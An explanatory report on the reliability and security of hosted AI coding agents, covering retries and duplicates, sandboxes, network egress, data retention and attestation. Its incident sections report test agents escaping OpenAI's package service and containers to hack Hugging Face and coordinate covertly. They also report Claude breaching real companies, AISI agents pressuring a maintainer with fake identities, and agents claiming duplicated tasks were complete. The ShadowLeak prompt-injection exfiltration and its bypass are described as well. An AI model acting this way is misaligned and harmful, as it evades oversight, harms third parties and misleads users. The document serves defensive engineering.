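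Checking whether a request went through doesn't prevent duplicates if the request is still on its way. For example, an agent finds the Sent folder empty and sends the email again, and then the original goes out as well. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because no error prompted the models to check.

Li proves that checking cannot solve the delay problem unless the agent knows how long a request might take. An agent that resends lost emails must at some point decide that an email is lost. If the email is only delayed past that point, the agent has the same evidence, so it resends the email and creates a duplicate. Waiting helps when the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed every required action exactly once in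 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure to only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

Adding keys to every action worked much better, cutting the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The models attached the keys in almost every episode without being told to. Automatic retries hidden from the model lowered the share of fully correct episodes from 72% to 50%. Adding a standard retry library to an agent's tools could therefore make the agent less reliable.

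The safest choice for an action without a key may be not to retry it. AWS lets developers of durable programs turn off retries for a step so that it runs at most once. An email might then never go out, but that is usually better than paying an invoice twice. The agent can also ask a person. When agents using Li's simulated services couldn't check whether an action had gone through, most asked a human operator, and they produced fewer duplicates than agents that could check and trusted the result.

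Agents are poor at reporting these mistakes. In 90% of the episodes where an agent caused a duplicate, it told the user that the task was complete. To find out whether a customer was charged twice, a user should check the billing record rather than the agent's summary.

A system can avoid repeating an action after a crash and still be unable to determine whether the action took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed and restarted a small agent system at chosen moments. In 200 tests, versions without safeguards repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. Xu then disabled the part that checks with the receiving service after a crash. The system still made no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per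 second as the least protected one. Xu ran it on a single machine with a test database as the target, so the slowdown could be quite different in a commercial service.

An agent can repeat an action even without a crash. Trofimov and Novikov studied agents whose own code failed partway through, after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries caused harm, with a wide range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an action, and the rest deleted the user's data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. Most cases came from a simulated shopping application, and many involved models from before 2025. An agent on a laptop can make these mistakes just as easily, and durable execution would not prevent them.

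### Cursor's one nine and two nines

Cursor's first system assigned each cloud agent to one server, which ran the agent's loop and saved its progress from time to time. If the server crashed, another took over from the last save. Ma acknowledges that the early beta often ran at "one 9" of reliability, meaning 90% of attempts succeeded, and credits the move to Temporal with raising it above two nines, or 99%.

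Ma does not say whether an attempt is a whole run, a single step, a minute of service or something else. ZenML's summary of Stribling's talk gives about 90% success for cloud agents under the old system and over 99% "activity success" under the new one. An activity is one step, so the second figure may not describe whole runs. If the two figures measure different things, they don't show that failures fell tenfold. Cursor's account makes a large improvement in reliability credible, but a customer can't use it to predict how many runs will fail.

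Small failure rates per step add up over a long run. Suppose a run has 500 steps, each succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so almost four runs in ten would have at least one failure. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, fewer than one run in a hundred would finish without a failure.

Retries make the whole task much more likely to succeed. If the system retries each failed step once, and the retry also succeeds 99.9% of the time, a step fails for good only once in a million. All 500 steps then succeed in about 99.95% of runs. This is the best argument for durable execution, which lets the system repeat one failed step without restarting the whole task.

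Real failures are often not independent. During a model outage, an immediate retry will probably fail for the same reason as the first attempt, so the system has to wait longer between attempts. A mistake by the model can also affect later steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Retrying a later step does not correct an earlier wrong assumption. But a failed tool call need not end a run, because the model can read the error and try something else. The 61% figure therefore illustrates how failures accumulate and does not predict the success rate of any real agent.

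Like Anthropic with Managed Agents, Cursor separated the agent loop, the state of the machine and the record of the conversation. Ma places the loop in Temporal, not on the virtual machine. Cursor stores the conversation separately and only ever adds to it. Before this change, opening an old conversation could make Temporal replay its whole workflow, which was slow and could fail if the code had changed since. Now Cursor's web servers read the stored conversation directly, so the user can view it even when no workflow is running.

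As of November 2026, no independent organisation appears to have published a measurement of how often hosted agents complete their runs. Outage trackers offer only a partial view. Pingoru's *Cloud Agents degradation* (2026) reports that some of Cursor's cloud agents failed to start for about an hour and a half on February 11. Pingoru also lists an incident of about an hour on May 4. Pingoru polls Cursor's status page for this information, so it can miss anything that Cursor does not announce.

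*Agent Mesh* (2026) examines 147 incidents on one agent platform in more depth, but the team that built the platform also diagnosed them. The paper acknowledges that the collection over-represents failures that someone found interesting enough to write down. The incidents can help engineers find likely causes, but they do not provide a failure rate that a buyer could compare with Cursor's.

### When the cloud machine is missing something

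A cloud agent can also finish without visible failure and still do worse work than it would on the user's laptop. Someone has to rebuild in the cloud whatever a local agent already has on the laptop. Ma calls a complete environment the biggest single factor in the quality of a cloud agent's work. When part of the environment is missing, the only sign is often slightly worse output, which a user may blame on the model.

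If the failing test needs a database that exists only on the user's laptop, an agent in the cloud cannot run the test properly. It may still read the code, guess at the fault, change a line and open a pull request. A reliability dashboard would probably count the run as a success because every server worked and every step returned a result, even though the agent never confirmed that its change fixed the fault.

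Cursor's instructions to its cloud agents may make this more likely. Ma explains that Cursor encourages them to be more autonomous than local agents, because an agent that stops to ask a question could wait hours before anyone notices. This makes sense for small obstacles, but an agent that cannot run the tests would often do better to stop and report the problem.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) shows why completion rates are not enough to judge an agent's work. It distinguishes how often an agent submits a change from how often that change passes the project's full set of tests. It reports five runs of each task with each model and warns in particular about agents that return the same wrong answer every time, because people usually take consistency as a good sign. Durable execution can raise the submission rate without improving the pass rate.

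To find out whether the environment is at fault, a team has to test it separately from the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats this distinction as central to evaluating agents. The team can run the project's tests on a fresh cloud machine before any agent uses it, or give the same model the same tasks on a laptop and in the cloud. If the cloud results are consistently worse, the machine is a more likely cause than the model. Ma supports the diagnosis with Cursor's experience but gives no figures for how much an incomplete environment reduces quality. Cursor now wants its agents to report missing passwords and blocked network access, and eventually to fix such problems without help.

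## How well does a virtual machine contain an agent?

A well-built virtual machine is good at keeping an agent's code away from the host computer and other customers' work. It does not limit what the agent does through an internet connection or an account that someone gave it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a UK government institute each disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during testing. The agents reached them over the network, and none needed to escape from a virtual machine. For most teams, network settings therefore deserve at least as much attention as the type of sandbox.

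### Which kernel answers the code

Every program relies on a kernel, the core of an operating system, to open files, use memory and send data. A program's requests to the kernel are called system calls. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

In a container, the host's kernel handles a program's system calls. Linux gives each container a separate view of files and processes, caps its memory and processor time, and can refuse certain system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter on system calls as the most important of these protections, but strict filters break software. A trivial program needs only 15 different calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224. An agent that installs packages and runs a project's tests will probably need many of them. Each permitted call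 goes straight to the kernel, which all containers on the machine share, so a flaw there can let code in one container take over the host. In May 2026, AWS warned its customers about a set of Linux kernel flaws that let a program gain privileges it should not have.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs in user space, which means that the host treats it as an ordinary program. When the failing test opens a file, the Sentry intercepts the system call and handles it with its own code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a call straight through, and it can make only a short list of calls to the host itself. An attacker who found a flaw in the Sentry would still face the normal Linux restrictions, so gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes the system as a two-layer sandbox.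 The drawback is that gVisor's developers have to rebuild every kernel feature that programs use, and they leave out the less common ones.

Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs, gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel. Cursor's Cloud Agents run on it, as does the AWS platform described in the previous section. Code in a microVM can use every feature of its kernel, because the design assumes that an attacker controls that kernel. To reach the host, the code would have to get past the processor's virtualization hardware and the program that simulates the machine's disk and network card. That program has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative, so there are fewer places for flaws. Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, so a provider can run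 one for every agent.

A microVM still shares the physical processor with its neighbours. The host's kernel also schedules each microVM and handles its disk reads and writes. Firecracker has flaws of its own. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), announced in April, describes one that might have let someone with full control of a microVM run code on the host. It affected only machines with an optional feature switched on, and taking over the host required further unusual conditions. AWS fixed the flaw and said that none of its services were affected. Firecracker also comes with a "jailer", a program that confines it in case someone breaks out of the microVM. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), announced in January, reports a flaw in the jailer.

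| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the code's system calls | The host's | gVisor's own, running as an ordinary program | A separate Linux kernel inside the microVM |
| Still shared with the host | Hardware and kernel | Hardware, and the kernel indirectly | Hardware, and the kernel indirectly |
| Main cost | Strict filters break software | Some software does not work, and some operations are slower | Memory and start-up time for another kernel |

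gVisor's developers reject the idea that a virtual machine is automatically safer than gVisor, since a virtual machine's security depends on how much of the host's code it exposes. Agache and colleagues argue that a boundary made of hardware and a small program is easier to defend than a full kernel. Both groups are describing their own product, and neither offers a direct test against the other. Either design is a clear improvement on an ordinary container for running code that a model has written or downloaded. Even before Firecracker, Amazon's Lambda service used containers only to separate one customer's programs from each other, and put different customers in different virtual machines.

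A product's name may not show which design the service uses. "Container" can mean a way of packaging software or a way of isolating it, and a service that accepts container packages may run each one inside a microVM. A buyer can find out by asking whether the agent's code shares a kernel with anyone else's.

### What a sound machine still lets through

An agent misled by a planted comment can send the project's code to an attacker's server without breaking out of the virtual machine. The machine has a network connection because the agent needs to download packages, and the stolen code leaves over that connection like any other traffic.

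An account with too many permissions creates the same problem. An agent whose credential lets it delete the company's production database can do so from inside the strongest sandbox, even if the credential is kept outside.

gVisor's developers make this point about their own product. Code has no need to break out if it can reach a vulnerable service over the network, and so "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

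### Closing the network

The simplest egress policy allows every outside address, and this is the default for Cursor's Cloud Agents. It saves setup work because the agent can reach any package or documentation page it needs, but a hijacked agent can also send data anywhere. Cursor offers two stricter modes. One permits a default set of addresses plus the team's allowlist (its list of approved destinations), and the other permits only the allowlist. Enterprise administrators can lock the choice for the whole organisation.

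The default allowlist in the sample platform from AWS covers GitHub, two public package registries and Amazon's own services, and each project can add more. The platform uses this list to filter name lookups. Before a machine can connect to github.com, it has to get the site's numeric address from a name server. The filter allows lookups for names on the list and can block the rest.

DNS lookups need filtering even when another firewall blocks connections to unlisted sites, because a lookup is a message that leaves the machine. A domain's owner controls the servers that answer lookups for it. A program could put stolen data into the name it looks up, and the owner would receive the data without any web connection.

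Filtering DNS lookups is not enough either, since a program that already knows a site's numeric address does not need to look it up. AWS acknowledges this gap and considers it acceptable for a confused agent, but not for a skilled attacker. A second firewall that checks the site name in each encrypted connection would close the gap, and costs roughly $274 a month for each place it is installed.

By default, the AWS filter records lookups of unlisted names but does not block them. AWS recommends studying the records for one or two weeks, adding whatever is missing from the list, and then turning on blocking. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking people's work, but if a team forgets the last step, unlisted names stay reachable. The filter also lets lookups through if it fails, so that an outage does not stop running agents. Every session shares one combined list, so a site that one project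 needs becomes available to all projects.

Even with a strict allowlist, a compromised agent can leak data through approved sites, so Cursor's claim that with restricted traffic such an agent "has nowhere to send data" is too strong. An allowlist usually cannot restrict which accounts the agent reaches on an approved site. The agent needs access to GitHub to upload its changes, but an attacker can have a GitHub account too, and stolen code can leave in a public comment or repository. The Comment and Control attack described earlier leaked secrets through GitHub in this way. AWS also allows every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, which it admits is broad. Those addresses include storage that any Amazon customer can rent.

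A proxy that reads each request can restrict an allowed connection, for example by permitting downloads from a site but refusing uploads. A company can also run a package service inside its own network, so that agents never contact the public registries directly. OpenAI had such a service in its research environment, and in July 2026 agents got out through it.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says it had left off the safeguards it applies to customers' agents to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that could fetch packages from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research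 model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

The package service was the main boundary that failed. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for each other, though they were supposed to work alone. While looking for answers to their test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production servers that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

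Containers failed as well. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their container. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through the package service. On July 19, agents broke out of a container that ran Artifactory. The boundary that failed was the Linux kernel, which the container shared with its host. The agents then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI's timeline of key events lists no escape from a virtual machine to the physical server beneath it.

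At one point the agents took over an application that a customer was running in a container on Modal, a cloud computing provider. They gained full control inside the container and used its internet connection to relay their requests. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had not been compromised, but the agents could still use the container as a base for attacking someone else.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. A monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity caused the package service to fail. Engineers rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the same service. Fixing individual flaws did not help much while every agent could still reach a complicated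 program that had its own internet access.

OpenAI's later repair changed the design by requiring a microVM for all work in that environment, blocking all outbound traffic at first, and eventually removing Artifactory. For high-risk work, OpenAI now describes two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it, so that a single failure should not open a route to the internet. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly.

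Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which says that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, published a separate 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the missed warning in June and the container breakout on July 19.

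### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both believed they had blocked access and neither had checked, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking any isolation.

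In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional one and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a harmful software package that stayed on a public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

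The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped its attack, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the newest model's behaviour but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A network boundary should work for all three models, however they react to such evidence.

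Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate of attacks could be much higher among runs with a working internet connection, but Anthropic does not say how many of the reviewed runs had one.

Anthropic says that testing every possible internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped it find the problem sooner. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. It also says that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the attacks. Clear instructions are worth giving, but they work only if the model follows them.

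### AISI's deliberate access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. As in the other two cases, it ran the models without the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

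Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are less informative than they look, because AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the worst episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

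No agent broke out of AISI's virtual machines or tried to. But AISI had not limited where the agents could go online, and had no monitor watching them as they worked. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring first flagged it on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring, and requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not.

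### How much this applies to ordinary cloud agents

None of these cases shows how often a customer's coding agent misbehaves. The developers had turned off safeguards, and the agents' task was to break into things. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products do, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

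The missing safeguards appear to matter a great deal. In what it calls preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated its test with the harness and instructions from its commercial products, and the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Two of these three claims come from companies judging their own products. A filter that recognises hacking exercises might also be less effective when a coding agent goes wrong halfway through an ordinary task.

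Agents have tried to get past their restrictions even on ordinary tasks that didn't involve hacking, at least in training. On May 8, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent was working on a spreadsheet that depended on files from Google Drive, but it couldn't finish because it had no internet access. It tried to compromise the package service to get the files, and failed. A customer's agent could easily face a similar obstacle, such as a link it cannot open or a package it cannot install, though it would normally have more safeguards than the agent in training did.

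The network conditions in these cases are more common than the missing safeguards. An agent on Cursor's default settings has open internet access, as AISI's agents did. A company that sends all downloads through an internal package service has the same kind of indirect route that failed at OpenAI. And any team can wrongly assume that a connection is closed, as Anthropic did.

That mistake is also the easiest to catch. Before giving an agent any work, a team can start a machine with the agent's exact settings. From that machine, the team can try to contact a site that should be blocked, look up an unlisted domain name, and upload a harmless file to an account on an approved site that the agent has no reason to use. If any of these attempts succeeds, a hijacked agent could do the same. The team should repeat the test after each change to the network, including changes to the services that the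 machine can reach.

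## What changes when a provider holds the loop, the data and the accounts?

A remote run leaves the user's code, conversations and secrets with the provider, some of them for months, and the user can delete only part of this on demand. The agent's network traffic leaves from the provider's servers, so an employer's own monitoring won't detect a hijacked agent sending data to an attacker. Encryption and separate accounts can limit how far a break-in at the provider spreads, but neither stops an agent from misusing data it is allowed to read. Whether a laptop would be safer depends largely on how carefully each machine is set up.

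### What a run leaves behind

Cursor divides the data from a Cloud Agent run into four classes, each with its own retention rule.

| Data | What it contains | How long Cursor keeps it | What the user can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime workspace | The repository, build files and tool state of a live run | Until the run has been idle for a set time; a new prompt restarts the timer | Cursor lists no separate control |
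| VM snapshots | Copies of the machine's disk, including the code | Until 90 days pass without use | Nothing on demand |
| Conversation state | Prompts, model responses, tool calls, code changes and artifacts | Indefinitely, by default | The transcript and artifacts |
| Secrets | Passwords, tokens and keys that the user has entered | Until the user removes them | Any of them, at any time |

Suppose the agent has repaired the failing test and the user wants to delete all data from the run. Archiving the agent in the dashboard only hides it. Deleting it through the Delete Agent API removes the transcript and artifacts but leaves the snapshot, which contains a copy of the code. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the 90-day limit restarts whenever an agent starts or resumes from a snapshot, so a snapshot that a team uses every week will never reach it. Cursor's assurance that it does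 not keep code indefinitely therefore applies only to snapshots that are no longer used.

Removing a secret from Cursor's store may not remove every copy. If a setup script wrote a password to a file, the snapshot probably contains that file. It is safer to cancel the password at the service that issued it. For cloud services, Cursor recommends short-lived identity tokens instead of stored keys. An expired token in an old snapshot is of little use to a thief.

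Cursor's published rules on deletion have been inconsistent. Cursor promises in *Privacy and Data Governance* to delete its copies of repositories "after the agent completes", which conflicts with the 90-day snapshots. Another copy of *Secrets & Network* gives 30 days instead of 90. In an earlier forum thread, *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said the company had not yet built a way for customers to set retention limits. Some enterprise teams can now have conversations deleted after 90 days, but snapshots still follow a separate rule. A company that needs a firm deletion date should get it in its contract.

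A provider that promises not to train on a team's code may still store it. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor does not train on what its Cloud Agents read, and most model providers have agreed not to keep any of it. According to the forum reply, neither arrangement covers the transcripts and snapshots on Cursor's own servers. Anthropic also stores the inputs and outputs of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to check for harmful use, so if a team chooses either model, both Cursor and Anthropic hold parts of its work. If the team uses Privacy Mode, Cursor requires an administrator to approve this first.

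The company holding the data can also change owners. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had acquired it. Before the sale closed, Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal agent, for SpaceX's AI unit. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* dates the staff's concern to the weeks before Grok Bot's launch in August. The investigation does not by itself show that anyone misused data, and it arose from work on Grok Bot, not Cloud Agents. But a subsidiary of a company that trains its own models now holds the snapshots of customers who approved Cursor as a supplier in 2025.

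### A theft outside the employer's view

In September 2025, the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour searching the web and, if the user allows it, their email. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their inbox, the agent read the instructions along with the genuine messages, and sent personal details from the inbox to the attacker's server by opening a web address. The user did not have to click on anything. Radware reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. The attack was a proof of concept, and Radware describes no real victims.

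Earlier attacks of this kind leaked data through the user's screen, for example when ChatGPT displayed an image from the attacker's site. In ShadowLeak, the request that leaked the data came from OpenAI's servers. The messages went from Google's mail service to OpenAI and then to the attacker, without crossing the employer's network. A company could have monitored every laptop and filtered every website its staff visited, and still had no record of the theft.

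A local agent that opened the same address would have connected from the user's machine. The employer's web gateway, a server that checks outgoing traffic, could have recorded a connection to an unfamiliar site. It might not have blocked the connection, and it could not have read what was sent unless it decrypts web traffic. Local monitoring misses plenty, but when the agent moves to the provider, the employer loses this chance of noticing and has to rely on whatever records the provider shares. Cursor's My Machines keeps some of this visibility because shell commands still connect from the user's computer, though web-based MCP tools do not.

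Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on September 3. Users did not have to do anything to get the fix, which is an advantage of software that runs on the provider's side. But they also had no way to tell when they had been exposed or when the exposure ended.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI's first repair stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but Radware found a way around it. Radware reported the bypass in late September, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

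OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a broader safeguard. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, collected by a program that has no access to users' conversations. The agent can open any address in the index automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or get the user's approval. OpenAI prefers this to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the safeguard covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

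This is a sensible fix for the route that ShadowLeak used. OpenAI claims only that it prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The fix does not make the pages or emails that the agent reads more trustworthy. A hijacked agent that can post messages from a connected account, for instance, could still send data out that way.

### One flaw, many customers

A provider's design mistake can affect all of its customers at once. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports such a mistake in Grok Build, an agent that makes apps from a user's description. Each app had a link containing four random words. According to the security firm Claroc, the links had up to 38 bits of randomness, or about 275 billion possibilities, so they would have been hard to guess.

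Grok Build put the random words in the site's name, in front of the company's domain. Some services record the names that computers look up and store them in databases anyone can search, so nobody had to guess the addresses. Google's Gemini puts the random part after the domain, where it does not appear in a lookup. Grok Build's choice exposed apps from thousands of users, including a hospital group, a fire department, six Fortune 500 companies and SpaceX's AI unit itself. Claroc estimates that about 2% held material rated high or critical in severity. The company took down 24 of its own apps but, according to Claroc, did not take down other customers' apps.

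Users had made these apps to share, so the case does not show that anyone broke into a store of transcripts or secrets. Still, a careful customer could have done little, since a stronger password for the Grok account would not have hidden the link.

A stolen administrator account could do similar damage. An enterprise administrator at a Cursor customer can set the network policy for the whole team, so a thief with that account could give every agent the team runs access to the internet. An account at the provider with enough privileges could reach many teams. Cursor says that its employees have no access to the code inside agents' virtual machines and that its security team monitors attempts to access it. That statement does not mention transcripts or snapshots, both of which can contain the same code.

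Moving to a shared provider can lower each customer's risk while exposing all of them to the same breach. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies run their own agents and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, ten of them will suffer one. If they all move to a provider with a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes everyone, each company's risk halves and the average falls to five companies a year, but any such breach now hits all 1,000 at once. A store of 1,000 companies' code is also a more attractive target than any one laptop, so the provider has to be much better defended than its customers to reach that 0.5%.

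### What keys and separate accounts protect

Cursor encrypts each agent's session data under a separate key, so a thief who copies the stored files and obtains one key can read only one session. Separate keys help much less if the thief controls the service that fetches them, because that service must be able to open any session a user requests.

Cursor also runs the agents' virtual machines in a separate AWS account from its other systems. An agent that broke out of its machine would still need another flaw, or a credential, to reach those other systems. But the transcripts and secrets are stored in Cursor's main backend, so an attacker who broke in there could take both without touching a virtual machine.

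With customer-managed keys, the customer holds the key needed to unlock the data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes this arrangement for the company's own services, including Managed Agents. The customer creates a key in its Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. Anthropic encrypts the stored data with a data key, then has the customer's key service encrypt that data key. To read the data, Anthropic has to ask the key service to decrypt the data key, and the customer's cloud provider logs the request. Cursor offers its enterprise customers a similar option.

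This protects well against stolen disks and backups, and lets the customer cut off a provider it no longer trusts. It works poorly in an emergency, however. Revocation can take up to an hour because Anthropic holds decrypted keys in a temporary cache, and requests already under way may still succeed. Anthropic also warns that revoking or disabling the key makes the protected data permanently inaccessible. A customer who did this on suspicion of an attack would lose its agents' work and the transcripts that might explain what happened. Audit logs would remain readable because the key doesn't protect them.

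The key also does not apply to data stored before the customer enabled it, to caches or to anything kept for less than 24 hours. Turning it on disables the agents' long-term memory, so some teams lose a feature they rely on.

None of these measures affects a hijacked agent in the middle of a task. The service has decrypted the data so that the agent can work, and a request made for the attacker unlocks it as well as one made for the user.

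### Evidence of which software is running

Even if stored data is encrypted, the customer must still trust the provider's running machines. Confidential computing reduces the trust required. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read, so someone who controls the host should see only scrambled data. Remote attestation gives the customer hardware evidence of which software is running inside the virtual machine.

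1. The customer's program sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor has already computed a fingerprint of the software that started the machine. Changing any part of that software would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version, and confirms that the number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
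5. If everything matches, the program sends the key to the repository, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can open it.

A dishonest administrator who replaced the harness with one that copied the code elsewhere would fail at step four and never receive the key.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones and computers. A device sends a request only after verifying that the server runs software listed in a public log. The system is only a partial precedent for agents, because its servers are designed to keep no data after answering a request, which is simpler than hosting an agent that needs a workspace for days.

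Cursor does not mention attestation in its security overview. Its virtual machines can present an identity token to another service, but Cursor signs the token, so the other service still has to trust Cursor. The signature on an agent's commits shows that they came from Cursor, but not whether a planted comment influenced them.

Even an accurate report leaves several risks. The fingerprint is useful only if someone has examined the software it identifies, and customers can't do that themselves if the provider keeps its source code private. The report usually describes the software that started the machine, so it would not cover a package that the agent downloads later. If the harness sends code to a model on an ordinary server, the code is no longer protected once it arrives there. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and physical attacks on the hardware remain possible.

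Attestation doesn't stop prompt injection, because it checks the software's identity and can't distinguish good instructions from bad ones. An approved harness could still run the command from the planted comment in the earlier example, and the attestation report would remain accurate. Chu (2026) argues more generally, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. A control at another layer can still limit the damage, as a closed network does.

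### Cursor's comparison with a laptop

Cursor, which sells cloud agents, says they carry "a different risk profile, not a worse one", but it supports this claim with reasoning rather than figures. It compares a locked-down virtual machine with an open laptop, whereas a fairer test would compare the two as people actually use them.

A local agent can also send out far more than its task needs. In July, the security researcher Cereblab found that the command-line version of Grok Build, which its maker presented as mostly local, was uploading whole repositories with their history. According to a Russian news report, *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), the tool sent 5.1 GB from a 12 GB test repository, although the request to the model needed only about 192 KB. It uploaded a repository even when told only to reply "OK". Another user reported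 that the tool had sent a home folder containing SSH keys and password-manager databases. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The company later stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data. Cereblab found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

Grok Build's users had many of the custody problems of a cloud agent without the benefit of an isolated machine. But Cereblab found the uploads by examining traffic leaving an ordinary computer. An outsider could not use this method to detect a provider copying files between its own servers.

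The table compares Cursor's Cloud Agents with an agent on a typical developer's laptop.

| | Developer's laptop | Cloud Agent's virtual machine | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in reach | Often everything the user can open | A copy of the repository and whatever the team adds | Virtual machine |
| Credentials in reach | Often SSH keys and signed-in accounts | Those the team supplies | Virtual machine |
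| Approval of commands | Cursor's desktop agent asks before each one | None | Laptop, if the user reads the requests |
| Network | Usually open | Open by default; the team can restrict it | Virtual machine, once restricted |
| Malware left by an attack | Stays on a computer the user needs | Goes with the machine, unless a snapshot saves it | Virtual machine |
| Copies of the code | On the laptop, plus what the agent sends out | Also in the provider's snapshots and transcripts | Laptop |
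| Noticing a leak | The employer can watch the traffic | The employer depends on the provider | Laptop |
| Break-in at the provider | Exposes what the provider has kept | Can expose code, transcripts and secrets | Laptop |

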